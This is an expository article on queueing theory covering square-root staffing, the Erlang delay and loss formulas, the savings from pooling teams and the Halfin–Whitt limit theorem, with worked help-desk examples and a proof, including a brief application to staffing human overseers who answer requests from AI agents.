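# Square-root staffing and the Halfin–Whitt regime: how many people a growing stream of requests needs

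## Offered load, random arrivals and the Erlang delay formula

Square-root staffing is a rule for deciding how many people should be on duty when requests arrive at unpredictable times and one team answers them all. It comes from queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines. The team needs enough people to carry its average workload, plus a margin that grows with the square root of that workload. The Halfin–Whitt regime, which Shlomo Halfin and Ward Whitt described in 1981, is the mathematical limit that explains why the rule works so well for large teams. The classic application is telephone call centres, but the same problem arises in hospitals, computer networks, and teams of people who answer requests from AI agents and driverless cars.

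The square-root staffing rule builds on older, simpler quantities. For example, a help desk with a single queue might receive an average of 20 requests an hour, each taking one person an average of six minutes. But one hour might bring 13 requests and the next 27, and one request might take thirty seconds while another takes a quarter of an hour. How many people does the desk need?

### Load and utilization

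The calculation starts from two numbers that a manager can measure. The request rate, λ, is the average number of requests arriving per unit of time. The handling time, τ, is the mean time a person spends on one request, excluding the wait before someone takes it up. It should include all the time that the request keeps the person from starting the next one. Call centres count the conversation, any time the caller spends on hold during it, and the notes the employee writes up afterwards (Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, *Telephone Call Centers*, 2003).

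The offered load is the arrival rate multiplied by the average service time, R = λτ. The units of time cancel, so R is the average number of people who would be busy if nobody had to wait. The help desk gets 20 requests an hour, each taking a tenth of an hour, so R = 2. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006), in *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System*, calculate the load for a financial-services call centre at its morning peak. With 2,000 calls an hour and six minutes a call, the load is 200, and they conclude that the centre must have more than 200 people on the phones.

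Utilization, ρ, is the share of on-duty time that people spend handling requests. With s people on duty, it equals R/s. Gans and colleagues give the example of a call centre that receives 2,850 one-minute calls every half hour, enough to keep 95 people constantly busy. The centre has 100 on duty, so each is busy 95% of the time. It employs 200 because each person spends only half the working day on the phone. Every formula below concerns the number of people on duty, not the number employed.

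Many papers measure time in units of the handling time, so that τ = 1, and write λ for the quantity called R here.

### Little's law

R counts busy people as a special case of Little's law, L = λW, under which the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) proves it in three lines. If a day begins and ends with the system empty, the total time that all requests spend in the system, divided by the length of the day, is the average number present. The same total divided by the number of requests is the average time each one spent. The first average therefore equals the second multiplied by the number of requests per unit of time, which is λ.

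Little's physical explanation is that a customer standing in line adds to the count and accumulates waiting time at the same moment. The argument does not require random arrivals, a constant rate through the day, or any particular order of service.

The "system" can be any part of the operation. If it is the people at work, the time inside is τ, so the average number of busy people is λτ = R. This holds for a team of any size that keeps up with its requests. If the system is the queue alone, the average number of requests waiting is λ times the mean wait.

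### Randomness, and why two people are too few

The average arrival rate and handling time don't determine the wait. If requests reached the help desk exactly three minutes apart and each took exactly six minutes, two people could handle them all with no queue. Queues form here because arrivals and handling times vary, so the model must include an assumption about how much they vary.

The standard model for arrivals is a Poisson process. In any short interval, the chance of a request is proportional to the interval's length and does not depend on what came before. This model is natural when requests come from many independent sources, each of which seldom sends one. At 20 an hour, an average of two requests arrive at the desk every six minutes. No requests arrive in about one in seven six-minute periods, and four or more arrive about as often.

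The usual assumption is that handling times follow an exponential distribution, under which short jobs are common and a few run very long. With a mean of six minutes, 63% of requests take less than the mean and 14% take more than twice as long. The distribution is also memoryless, so a request that has already taken ten minutes still has six to go on average. This property simplifies the mathematics but rarely holds exactly. Green and colleagues report that studies of real calls found handling times closer to a lognormal distribution, with a variance between one and two times the square of the mean. An exponential distribution's variance equals the square of its mean. They consider the exponential reasonable in such cases but advise checking it in every new application. Arrivals that cluster more than a Poisson process allows are a more serious problem, which a later section covers.

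In the M/M/s queue, arrivals and handling times are memoryless (Markovian), hence the two Ms. A team of s people, each able to take any request, serves one shared queue in order of arrival, and requesters never give up. Gans and colleagues call this the simplest and most widely used model in call-centre management, but also an oversimplification for many purposes, because it leaves out impatient callers and problems that take several calls to resolve.

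If the help desk has exactly two people, matching the load of two, it falls behind. The queue never settles into a steady state, in which the chance of finding any given number of requests present no longer changes with time. By Little's law, an average of two people would be busy in a steady state, so neither could ever be idle. But random gaps between requests guarantee some idle minutes.

Idle minutes lead to a backlog because people who answer requests can't work ahead the way a factory can build stock on a slow morning. The time lost in a lull is missing when the next cluster of requests arrives. The backlog grows gradually, so it can be easy to miss. Starting from an empty queue, two people would have on average roughly a dozen requests waiting after eight hours, and a new request would then wait more than half an hour. Over longer periods the backlog grows without limit. A team therefore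 needs s greater than R. Green and colleagues describe the surplus as insurance against variation, and the queueing model as the way to calculate how much is needed.

### The Erlang formulas

The chance that a request must wait follows from balancing arrivals against completions. Over a long period, the number of requests present rises from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back. Requests arrive at rate λ, and each busy person completes them at rate 1/τ. So the share of time with k + 1 requests present is R/(k + 1) times the share with k, as long as k + 1 is no more than s. Beyond that point everyone is busy, and the ratio stays at R/s, which is ρ.

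For the help desk with three people, an empty desk is given a weight of 1. The weights for one, two and three requests are then 2, 2 and 4/3, and each later weight is two-thirds of the one before. The weights for three or more requests, when everyone is busy, add up to 4, and all the weights add up to 9, so everyone is busy 4/9 of the time. Because Poisson requests arrive independently of the state of the desk, the same fraction of them, 44%, arrive when everyone is busy and have to wait.

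With four people, the weights are 1, 2, 2, 4/3 and 2/3, and each later weight is half the one before. The weights for four or more requests in the system add up to 4/3, out of a total of 23/3, so the delay probability falls to 4/23, or 17%. With two people, the weights are 1, 2, 2, 2 and so on without end, so they have no finite sum, which is the algebraic form of the failure above.

Written out for any load and team size, this calculation is the Erlang C formula, here in the form that van Leeuwaarden, Mathijsen and Zwart (2017) use in *Economies-of-scale in resource sharing systems*:

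$$C(s,R)=\frac{R^s/s!}{(1-\rho)\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}R^k/k!\;+\;R^s/s!},\qquad \rho=\frac{R}{s}<1.$$

Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician, joined the Copenhagen Telephone Company in 1908. Heyde writes in *Erlang, Agner Krarup* that Erlang showed in 1909 that calls made at random follow the Poisson law, and that he published the formulas for waiting and for lost calls in 1917. Technion's *Erlang B/C/A in the QED Regime* (2002) records that he also used a square-root margin, long before anyone proved the limit theorem behind it.

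His formula for lost calls, Erlang B, describes an exchange without a queue. The difference, as INFORMS's *Queueing Models*, a history of the field, explains it, lies in what happens to a caller who finds every line busy: under B the caller leaves and never returns, and under C the caller waits. The blocking probability, the share of callers lost, is

$$B(s,R)=\frac{R^s/s!}{\sum_{k=0}^{s}R^k/k!}.$$

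Few oversight teams would want to lose requests, but Erlang B earns its place in two ways. It is easy to compute. Zeltyn (2005), in *Classical Queueing Models*, gives a recursion that begins with B = 1 for a team of zero and adds one person at a time:

$$B(s,R)=\frac{R\,B(s-1,R)}{s+R\,B(s-1,R)}.$$

This avoids the enormous powers and factorials that a team of several hundred would otherwise involve. And a short relation, which the Technion notes credit to the teletraffic engineer Conny Palm, converts the answer into the delay probability:

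$$C=\frac{B}{(1-\rho)+\rho B}.$$

The proof of the Halfin–Whitt theorem uses this relation. For the help desk, with R = 2, the recursion gives B = 1, 2/3, 2/5, 4/19 and 2/21 for teams of zero to four, and Palm's relation converts the last two to C = 4/9 and 4/23, as before. C is larger than B whenever there is any load, because a caller who waits instead of leaving will keep somebody busy later, when others arrive.

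### How long the wait lasts

When everyone is busy, the team finishes requests at a rate of s/τ while new ones arrive at R/τ. The difference, (s − R)/τ, is the rate at which the team can work off a queue. Zeltyn derives the full distribution of waits from it. A request that has to wait does so for an exponentially distributed time with mean τ/(s − R). Since only a fraction C of requests wait at all, the mean over all requests, including those that someone takes at once, is

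$$\text{mean wait}=\frac{C\,\tau}{s-R},$$

and the share that waits longer than a time t is $C\,e^{-(s-R)t/\tau}$. For the help desk:

| R = 2, τ = 6 minutes | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 67% | 50% |
| Delay probability | 44% | 17% |
| Mean wait of requests that wait | 6 min | 3 min |
| Mean wait of all requests | 2 min 40 s | 31 s |
| Average number waiting | 0.89 | 0.17 |
| Share waiting over 10 minutes | 8.4% | 0.6% |

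Adding a fourth person cuts the mean wait by 80%. The last row matters when a late answer is useless. In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, and applies the M/M/s model to the requests that such systems send to human overseers. Here, an AI agent is any software system or vehicle that asks for help, and an overseer is a person on duty who answers. In one of Besanson's examples, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is held until a manager rules on it, and the system refuses it if no ruling comes within 600 seconds.

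Besanson tests whether such oversight works by comparing the mean wait with the time limit, but this test is too lenient. With three people at the help desk, the mean wait is well under three minutes, yet about one request in twelve would still be waiting after ten minutes. The true share of timeouts would be somewhat lower, because refused requests leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. Even so, a team with a hard deadline should plan from the distribution of waits, not the mean. Besanson also gives the request rate per AI agent, but the formula needs the total rate from all the agents the team serves.

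By the mean-wait formula, equally busy groups of different sizes can have very different waits. A single person who is 95% busy has a surplus, s − R, of a twentieth of a person, and requests wait on average 19 handling times. The hundred people in the example from Gans and colleagues are also 95% busy, but their surplus is five people. Under the same assumptions, about half of their callers wait, and the mean wait over all callers is six seconds, a tenth of a handling time.

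## Why the margin grows with the square root of the load, and what merging teams saves

The Erlang C formula gives the right surplus of people, s − R, for any one load, but it does not make plain how the surplus should change as the load grows. Gans and colleagues give the example of a manager who asks how many more people to put on duty if the request rate doubles. With Erlang C, the only way to find out is to do the whole calculation again. The square-root rule gives the answer almost at sight:

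$$s = R + \beta\sqrt{R}.$$

The surplus β√R, where R is the load, is called safety staffing. A manager raises β, the safety factor, to make waits rarer. With β = 1, a load of 100 needs a surplus of 10 people, and a load of 200 needs about 14. Doubling the load therefore increases the surplus by only 41%.

### A team that never runs out of people

The square root comes from the infinite-server model, in which a team has an unlimited number of people. Work on each request starts as soon as it arrives, so there is no queue, and only the number of busy people varies.

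If every request takes exactly six minutes, the people busy now are those whose requests arrived in the last six minutes, one person for each. The number of Poisson arrivals in a period of length τ has a Poisson distribution with mean λτ, which is R. If handling times vary, the same argument works for each length separately. The three-minute requests, for example, form their own Poisson stream, and the people busy with them are those whose requests arrived in the last three minutes. Independent Poisson counts add up to another Poisson count, so the total number of busy people is still Poisson with mean R. Green and colleagues point out that this result is exact and depends on the handling times only through their mean.

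The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so the standard deviation of the number of busy people is √R. With a load of 100, that number typically differs from its average by about 10. With a load of 10,000, it differs by about 100, which is ten times as many people but only 1% of the load rather than 10%. A margin of β√R therefore covers β standard deviations whatever the load.

For large R the Poisson distribution is close to a normal distribution. If the real team of s people behaved like the imaginary one, an arriving request would have to wait whenever s or more people were busy, and the delay probability would be

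$$P(\text{delay}) \approx 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-R}{\sqrt{R}}\right) = 1-\Phi(\beta),$$

where Φ(β) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below β. This gives a delay probability of 16% for β = 1 and 2.3% for β = 2. Green and colleagues suggest β = 2 as a rule of thumb for avoiding congestion without excessive capacity, and consider the normal approximation good when the load is at least about 5 and the target quality of service is high.

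The approximation understates delay because a real team has a limited number of people. Suppose the load is 100, the team has 110 people, and 120 requests are present. The imaginary team would have 120 people working and finish requests at a rate of 120/τ. The real team has ten requests in the queue and finishes only 110/τ, so the crowding lasts longer and more new requests arrive during it. By the Erlang C formula, 24% of requests wait, compared with 16% under the normal approximation. With 120 people, the figures are 3.3% and 2.3%. The error shrinks because a well-staffed team rarely has a queue, and without a queue the two models are the same.

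Peter Kolesar and Linda Green tested the approximation on cases including police patrol, telemarketing and cash machines in *Insights on service system design from a normal approximation to Erlang's delay formula* (1998). They start from the largest delay probability that a manager will accept, find the matching β in a table of the normal distribution, and compute the team size s. The result tends to be slightly too low, and they report that adding one person typically gives the exact answer. One extra person is not enough for a load of 100 and a target of 10%. The normal table gives β = 1.28 and a team of 113, but under Erlang C 14% of requests would then wait, and meeting the target takes 115 people. Halfin and Whitt's corrected relation between β and delay gives β = 1.42 and the right team size.

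### Three ways for a team to grow

Square-root growth falls between two staffing habits that seem natural. Technion's *QED Q's* (2006), a lecture on call centres, illustrates one of them with a Harvard case study of First National City Bank. If one employee could process 80 transactions a day, the manager hired one more each time the daily load rose by 80. This keeps spare capacity constant as the department grows.

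The lecture models such a department with a handling time of seven and a half minutes and always one person more than the load. With two people for a load of 1, each is busy half the time and the mean wait is two and a half minutes. With 51 people for a load of 50, utilization is 98% and the mean wait is 6 minutes 18 seconds. With 451 people for a load of 450, utilization is 99.8% and the mean wait is 7 minutes 4 seconds. The delay probability rises from 33% to 94% over the same range. The mean wait levels off at a single handling time because, when almost everyone is always busy, the team acts like one very fast worker with a fixed amount of spare capacity.

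The other habit is to add people in proportion to the load, which keeps utilization constant. For example, a team might always have 20% more people than the load requires.

The table compares the two habits with the square-root rule. All three teams start with 30 people, a load of 25 and a handling time of five minutes. At that size, utilization is 83%, a quarter of requests wait, and the mean wait over all requests is 15 seconds. The later figures come from the Erlang C formula.

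| | Always 5 extra people | Extra people = √R | Extra people = 20% of R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Load 100:** people on duty | 105 | 110 | 120 |
| Utilization | 95% | 91% | 83% |
| Delay probability | 52% | 24% | 3% |
| Mean wait | 31 s | 7 s | 0.5 s |
| **Load 2,500:** people on duty | 2,505 | 2,550 | 3,000 |
| Utilization | 99.8% | 98% | 83% |
| Delay probability | 88% | 23% | almost 0 |
| Mean wait | 53 s | 1.4 s | almost 0 |

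The differences arise because the margins cover different numbers of standard deviations. Five extra people cover one standard deviation at a load of 25, half of one at 100, and a tenth of one at 2,500. A 20% margin covers one, two and ten standard deviations at the same loads. Only the square-root margin covers the same number at every load, so only its delay probability stays nearly constant.

These patterns define three regimes. In the efficiency-driven regime, the margin becomes much smaller than √R as the load grows, and in the limit every request waits. In the quality-driven regime, the margin becomes much larger than √R, and in the limit no request waits. In the Halfin–Whitt regime, β stays fixed as the load grows. It is also called the quality-and-efficiency-driven (QED) regime, because utilization approaches 100% while a stable share of requests still gets an immediate answer.

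A regime describes how staffing changes with load, so a single team does not strictly belong to any one regime. Thirty people for a load of 25 fit all three rules. The difference can be hard to see even at somewhat larger sizes. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues simulated queues under the three rules with β = 0.5 and loads of 10, 50 and 100. The results looked similar at a load of 10, but at 50 and 100 no request in the simulated run had to wait under proportional staffing.

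People nevertheless apply the names to existing operations according to the share of requests that wait. Gans and colleagues describe a catalogue retailer that took 765 calls in its peak hour with about 95 people on the phones. The staff were busy about 65% of the time and callers waited about one second, which makes the operation quality-driven. E-mail support and many free help desks are efficiency-driven, because nearly every request waits about as long as it takes to handle one. The QED example is a health insurer with 12 call centres, whose staff were busy 91% of the time. About 40% of callers waited, and the mean wait was 31 seconds, a tenth of the time a call took.

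The first few people in the margin shorten the wait most. In another of Technion's examples, 1,599 calls an hour at 3 minutes 45 seconds each produce a load just below 100. With exactly 100 people, the mean wait would be almost an hour. With 102 it falls to 1 minute 24 seconds. With 105 it falls to 23 seconds, half the callers are answered immediately, and utilization is still 95%. A quality-driven team pays for many more people who hardly change the wait. In this example, another 15 would remove most of the remaining delay, but the mean wait would fall by less than 23 seconds.

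### Why a large team can be busier

Dividing the load by the staff that the rule gives makes utilization a simple function of load:

$$\rho=\frac{R}{R+\beta\sqrt{R}}=\frac{1}{1+\beta/\sqrt{R}}.$$

With β = 1, this gives:

| Offered load R | Unrounded staff | Rounded up | Margin as share of load | Utilization, unrounded staff | Utilization, rounded staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.2 | 14 | 32% | 76% | 71% |
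| 100 | 110 | 110 | 10% | 91% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1,031.6 | 1,032 | 3.2% | 97% | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 1% | 99% | 99% |

The idle share of working time is roughly β/√R in a large team, so halving it takes about four times the load. Most of the efficiency gained from scale comes while the load is still small. Going from a load of 10 to 100 raises utilization by about 15 percentage points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only two.

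Whitt (1992), in *Understanding the Efficiency of Multi-Server Service Systems*, concluded that the appropriate utilization typically rises with the number of people serving the queue. He also showed that more variable arrivals or handling times lower the utilization a team can sustain at a given quality of service.

Setting a single utilization target for teams of different sizes is therefore a mistake. Suppose an organisation sees a pool of 110 people working well at 91% utilization and sets the same target for a team with a load of 10. That team would get 11 people. By the Erlang C formula, 68% of its requests would wait, and its mean wait would be almost thirty times that of the large pool.

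### What merging teams saves

A pool is a group of people any of whom can take the next request from one shared queue. Suppose that k equal teams with separate queues carry a total load of R. Each has a load of R/k and needs R/k + β√(R/k) people. Multiplying by k gives the total for all the teams, which can be compared with the requirement for a single pool:

$$\text{separate teams: } R+\beta\sqrt{kR},\qquad \text{one pool: } R+\beta\sqrt{R}.$$

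When k teams merge, the work takes as many people as before, but the margin shrinks by a factor of √k. Separate teams must each keep a reserve for their own busy spells. A merged team needs less because a busy spell in one of the original teams often coincides with a quiet spell in another.

With β = 1, a team with a load of 10 needs 13.2 people, which rounds up to 14, so ten such teams need 140. One pool handling their combined load of 100 needs 110, a saving of 30 people, or 21%.

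Part of the saving of 30 comes from rounding. Without rounding, the separate teams would need 131.6 people, so the square root accounts for 21.6 of the saving and rounding for the other 8.4. Rounding up also gives the small teams slightly better service than β = 1 implies. With 14 people in each team, 17% of requests wait, compared with 24% in the pool of 110. The pool would need 112 people to match 17%, which would reduce the saving to 28. Even with 110 people, the pool has a shorter mean wait. At six minutes a request, the mean wait is about 9 seconds in the pool and 16 seconds in the separate teams, because the pool has ten more people than its load requires and each small team has four, so the pool's queue clears faster.

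An organisation can get half of the 30-person saving by merging the ten teams only in pairs. Each pair has a load of 20 and needs 25 people, for a total of 125.

Merging benefits the smallest teams most. At β = 1, a team with a load of 10 needs a margin of 3.2 people on its own, and a pool with a load of 100 needs 10. If they merge, the combined margin is 10.5. The small team therefore adds only half a person to the pool's margin, while the large pool itself gains little.

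The saving depends on the load staying the same after the merger. People may take longer over requests from an unfamiliar part of the business, and R rises in proportion to handling time. In the example of ten teams, handling times would have to rise by about 29% before the pool needed 140 people again. Teams that do similar work would probably stay well below that, but specialists covering for one another could exceed it. The saving also requires that the teams' busy periods be independent. If one event sends all ten teams a burst of requests at once, no team is free to help the others.

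### Shorter waits instead of fewer people

An organisation can also merge its queues and keep all its staff. If the ten teams become one pool of 140, utilization stays at 71%, but only about one request in 10,000 has to wait. With separate queues, a request can wait in one team while someone in another has nothing to do. Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues explain that a central queue prevents this, because no one can be idle while a request is waiting. Routing requests between separate queues can provide part of the same benefit.

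Merging teams can shorten waits or reduce staff, but a business case should not claim the full benefit of both. In an example from Technion, four call centres each have a load of 25 and 30 people, so together they employ 120 on each shift. Merged, they form the team shown in the growth table above at a load of 100. If the manager keeps all 120 people, the mean wait falls from 15 seconds to half a second. Keeping the delay probability roughly where it was takes 110 people, and the mean wait still falls to 7 seconds. Keeping the mean wait at about 15 seconds takes only 107 people, but then 38% of callers wait instead of 25%.

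Merging nine such centres could reduce the staff from 270 to 240 without changing the probability that a caller has to wait, or to 233 without changing the mean wait. Going from 240 to 233 would increase the share of callers who have to wait.

Gans and colleagues give the general result for merging m identical centres. If the merged centre follows the square-root rule, the probability of delay stays the same and the average wait of delayed callers falls by a factor of √m. If it keeps only the margin that a single centre had, that average wait stays the same, but a larger share of callers is delayed. If it keeps all the staff, the average wait of delayed callers falls by a factor of m, and a smaller share of callers is delayed.

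### From telephone practice to a theorem

Erlang set out his square-root margin in a 1924 paper, *On the Rational Determination of the Number of Circuits*, which according to Technion first appeared in print in 1948, in a volume on his life and work. Gans and colleagues note his report that the Copenhagen Telephone Company had used such rules since 1913. Gamarnik and Momčilović (2007), in *Steady-state analysis of a multi-server queue in the Halfin-Whitt regime*, credit him with examining this kind of growth numerically for both the delay model and the loss model. According to Mandelbaum (2007), in *Service Engineering (Science, Management)*, Erlang turned to approximations because he had already recognised that the exact formulas give little insight into the trade-off between efficiency and service in large systems.

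The infinite-server argument has a separate origin. Green and colleagues trace its use in telephone engineering to E. C. Molina, whose 1922 "lost-calls-held" model approximated Erlang's loss formula. According to INFORMS, Molina and Thornton Fry also urged American telephone companies to use Erlang's formulas and probability theory more widely. Green and colleagues add that researchers did not at first consider the infinite-server model, the normal approximation, the staffing rule and the limiting regime together.

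Gans and colleagues quote a 1984 paper by Sze on the Bell System's operators, who often worked in teams of 100 to 300. During busy periods, 90% to 95% of the operators were occupied, yet only about half of the customers had to wait. Sze observed that approximations existed for heavy traffic and for light traffic, but that these teams fell between the two. Square-root staffing was slow to spread beyond telephone engineering. As late as 1998, Kolesar and Green called their normal approximation "little used" and argued that operations managers should adopt it. But in 2004, Borst, Mandelbaum and Reiman described square-root staffing in *Dimensioning Large Call Centers* as a long-existing rule of thumb.

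Gans and colleagues credit Jagerman with the first formal analysis of the square-root rule, in 1974. He studied the loss model, which has no queue, and showed that when such a system grows by the rule, the share of lost calls falls in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of servers.

In *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* (1981), Halfin and Whitt studied the delay model by letting the team grow and utilization approach 100% while holding the delay probability fixed. In this limit, as in a typical working system, some requests wait and others do not. Two earlier kinds of limit theorem did not fit such a system. One kept the number of people fixed and let utilization approach 100%, so that in the limit an arriving request was almost certain to wait. The other let the request rate and the team grow together at a fixed utilization below 100%, so that a request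 was almost certain not to wait. In Halfin and Whitt's numerical comparisons, their approximation was more accurate than the older ones for large teams at the loads usually found in practice.

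## The Halfin–Whitt limit theorem

With a safety factor of 1, the delay probability fell only from 25% to 23% as the load in the earlier comparison grew from 25 to 2,500. By the Halfin–Whitt theorem, it approaches 22.3% as the load grows without limit. The theorem also shows that only square-root staffing can keep this limit strictly between 0 and 1.

### The statement

The theorem concerns a sequence of M/M/s queues in which the load R and the team size s both grow without limit, while utilization ρ = R/s stays below 1. It uses two functions from the standard normal distribution:

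$$\varphi(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}e^{-x^2/2},\qquad \Phi(x)=\int_{-\infty}^{x}\varphi(u)\,du.$$

φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. As s grows,

$$C(s,R)\to\alpha,\;\;0<\alpha<1\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad(1-\rho)\sqrt{s}\to\beta,\;\;0<\beta<\infty,$$

and the two limits determine each other through

$$\alpha=g(\beta)=\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\Phi(\beta)/\varphi(\beta)}.$$

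(1 − ρ)√s equals (s − R)/√s, which is the safety factor β with √s in the denominator instead of √R. For a load of 100 and a team of 110, it is 0.95, while β is 1. In general it equals β times √ρ, and √ρ tends to 1, so the condition on the right is the square-root rule in another form. Rounding s to a whole number changes β by at most 1/√R, which tends to 0.

A planner uses the right-to-left implication: if β is held fixed, the delay probability converges to g(β) as the team grows. By the converse, if 30% of requests, for example, are to wait however large the team becomes, its margin must grow in proportion to √R.

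| β | Limiting delay probability g(β) | Infinite-server approximation 1 − Φ(β) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.223 | 0.159 |
| 1.5 | 0.085 | 0.067 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.023 |

As β rises from 0, g falls continuously from 1 towards 0, so each delay probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to exactly one β. The values in the last two columns get closer because both functions are close to φ(β)/β when β is large.

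The version in *Heavy-Traffic Limits for Queues with Many Exponential Servers* is more general than the one above. Gamarnik and Goldberg (2010), in *On the rate of convergence to stationarity of the M/M/N queue*, note that it requires exponential handling times but allows any arrival stream in which the times between arrivals are independent and identically distributed, subject to minor technical conditions. The scaling is older than the theorem. According to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Queues in the Halfin-Whitt or QED regime*, Félix Pollaczek studied telephone lines with constant call lengths in 1930 and complained that his approximation failed in the most important case, a large group of lines close to full use. He then let 1 − ρ shrink in proportion to 1/√s and found the limit for that model.

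### The proof

Van Leeuwaarden and colleagues prove the theorem by finding the limit of the Erlang B formula and converting it to Erlang C. Multiplying the top and bottom of Erlang B by e^(−R) turns both into Poisson probabilities. If Y has a Poisson distribution with mean R, then

$$B(s,R)=\frac{P(Y=s)}{P(Y\le s)}.$$

The denominator needs only the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many independent quantities is approximately normal. When R is a whole number, Y has the same distribution as the sum of R independent Poisson counts, each with mean 1. Its mean and variance are both R, so

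$$P(Y\le s)=P\!\left(\frac{Y-R}{\sqrt R}\le\frac{s-R}{\sqrt R}\right)\to\Phi(\beta).$$

The numerator is the chance of one exact value, which shrinks to zero, and the proof needs to know how fast. Stirling's formula says that s! is close to √(2πs)(s/e)^s when s is large. Therefore

$$P(Y=s)=e^{-R}\frac{R^s}{s!}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\,e^{s-R}\left(\frac{R}{s}\right)^{s}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\exp\{s\,[(1-\rho)+\ln\rho]\}.$$

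Since ρ is close to 1, ln ρ is approximately −(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ)²/2. The two terms in 1 − ρ cancel, leaving an exponent of −s(1 − ρ)²/2, which tends to −β²/2. The next term in the expansion, −s(1 − ρ)³/3, is of order 1/√s and vanishes. So √s P(Y = s) tends to φ(β), and dividing by the limit of the denominator gives

$$\sqrt{s}\,B(s,R)\to\frac{\varphi(\beta)}{\Phi(\beta)}.$$

This is Jagerman's result for the loss model, now with its constant. Technion's *QED (QD, ED) Queues*, lecture notes from the same course as the earlier examples, reaches it more quickly by treating P(Y = s) as the area of a slice under the bell curve with width 1/√R and height φ(β). This approximation is correct, but the central limit theorem alone does not justify it, because the error in the normal approximation can be as large as the slice itself. Stirling's formula provides the missing justification.

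Palm's relation between the two Erlang formulas becomes simpler upside down:

$$\frac1C=\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}=\rho+\frac{(1-\rho)\sqrt s}{\sqrt s\,B}\;\to\;1+\frac{\beta\,\Phi(\beta)}{\varphi(\beta)}.$$

That is the reciprocal of g(β), which proves the first half of the theorem.

With 110 people and a load of 100, B is 2.75% and √s B is 0.288, which matches its limit to three decimal places. The exact calculation gives 1/C = 0.909 + 0.953/0.288 = 4.22, so 23.7% of requests wait. The limit gives 1/C = 4.48, or 22.3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from replacing 0.909 and 0.953 by 1. A later section examines this difference for small teams.

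The inverted relation also shows why the margin has to be of order √R. When the load is close to the team size, B shrinks like 1/√s. If 1 − ρ shrinks faster, the ratio (1 − ρ)/B goes to 0 and C goes to 1. If 1 − ρ shrinks more slowly, or not at all, the ratio grows without limit and C goes to 0. The ratio converges to a positive number only if 1 − ρ and B shrink at the same rate.

To prove the converse rigorously, suppose that the delay probability tends to some α between 0 and 1, and let β be the one value with g(β) = α. If (1 − ρ)√s did not tend to β, then for some small fixed ε > 0, infinitely many teams in the sequence would have a value above β + ε, or infinitely many would have one below β − ε. Teams above β + ε have at least as many people as teams staffed at β + ε for the same loads. Because adding people always lowers the Erlang C probability, their delay probability could not exceed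 g(β + ε) in the limit, and g(β + ε) is less than α. Similarly, the delay probability of teams below β − ε could not be less than g(β − ε) in the limit, and g(β − ε) is more than α. Either outcome contradicts the assumption. Technion uses this argument for the Erlang B formula, and it also works here because both formulas decrease as the team grows.

### Busy spells and idle spells

The algebra gives the right answer but little intuition for why a team working near capacity should have someone free most of the time. The Technion slides *Markovian N-Server Queues* give a more physical derivation, which divides time into periods when everyone is busy and periods when at least one person is free.

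A busy spell starts when a request takes the last free person, and it ends when someone finishes a request and no others are waiting. During the spell, the team completes s requests and receives R per handling time, on average. The spell therefore lasts τ/(s − R) on average, the same as for a single worker who is s times as fast. This is approximately τ/(β√s).

An idle spell ends when a request arrives and finds exactly s − 1 people busy. Until then the team behaves like a loss system with s − 1 people, because no queue can form. Requests that end the spell therefore arrive at rate λB(s − 1, R), so an idle spell lasts 1/[λB(s − 1, R)] on average. By the limit for Erlang B, this is approximately τΦ(β)/(φ(β)√s).

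Both lengths shrink like 1/√s. Their ratio settles at a fixed number, and so does the share of time when everyone is busy:

$$\frac{\text{busy}}{\text{busy}+\text{idle}}\to\frac{1/\beta}{1/\beta+\Phi(\beta)/\varphi(\beta)}=g(\beta).$$

For a load of 100, a team of 110 and a handling time of three minutes, periods when the whole team is busy last 18 seconds on average, and the periods between them last 58 seconds. The whole team is therefore busy at once 24% of the time.

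### How long requests wait

The M/M/s model gives a mean wait of τ/(s − R) among requests that wait at all. With s − R = β√R, this becomes

$$E[\text{wait}\mid\text{delayed}]=\frac{\tau}{\beta\sqrt R},\qquad E[\text{wait}]\approx\frac{g(\beta)\,\tau}{\beta\sqrt R}.$$

At a fixed β, both means shrink like 1/√R. The share of all requests that wait longer than t is approximately g(β)e^(−β√R t/τ).

With R = 100, β = 1 and τ = 3 minutes, delayed requests wait an average of 180/10 = 18 seconds. In the limit, 22.3% of requests wait, so the mean wait over all requests is about 4 seconds; the exact formula gives 4.3 seconds. Fewer than 1% wait longer than a minute. If the load rises to 400 and the team to 420, the mean wait falls to 9 seconds for delayed requests and 2 seconds for all requests.

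Other safety factors give these limiting values at the same load and handling time:

| β | People on duty | Mean wait of delayed requests | Mean wait of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 36 s | 18 s |
| 1 | 110 | 18 s | 4 s |
| 1.5 | 115 | 12 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 120 | 9 s | 0.2 s |

The overall mean falls much faster than the mean among delayed requests because a larger margin also reduces the number of requests that wait.

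As the load R grows, the average queue gets longer, even though the average wait gets shorter. By Little's law, the average number of requests waiting is about g(β)√R/β. With β = 1, that is 2.2 requests at a load of 100 and 22 at a load of 10,000. But the larger team completes a hundred times as many requests per hour, so its queue clears in a tenth of the time.

In a large team, the length of the queue also becomes a good guide to how long a new request will wait. Technion derives this from Haji and Newell's (1971) result that when a request leaves the queue, the requests behind it are exactly those that arrived while it waited. At a load of 100, an average of 10 requests arrive during an 18-second wait, with a standard deviation of about 3. At a load of 10,000, the matching wait is 1.8 seconds, and an average of 100 requests arrive during it, with a standard deviation of 10. As a share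 of the queue, the uncertainty falls from about a third to a tenth, and it disappears in the limit.

### The Halfin–Whitt diffusion

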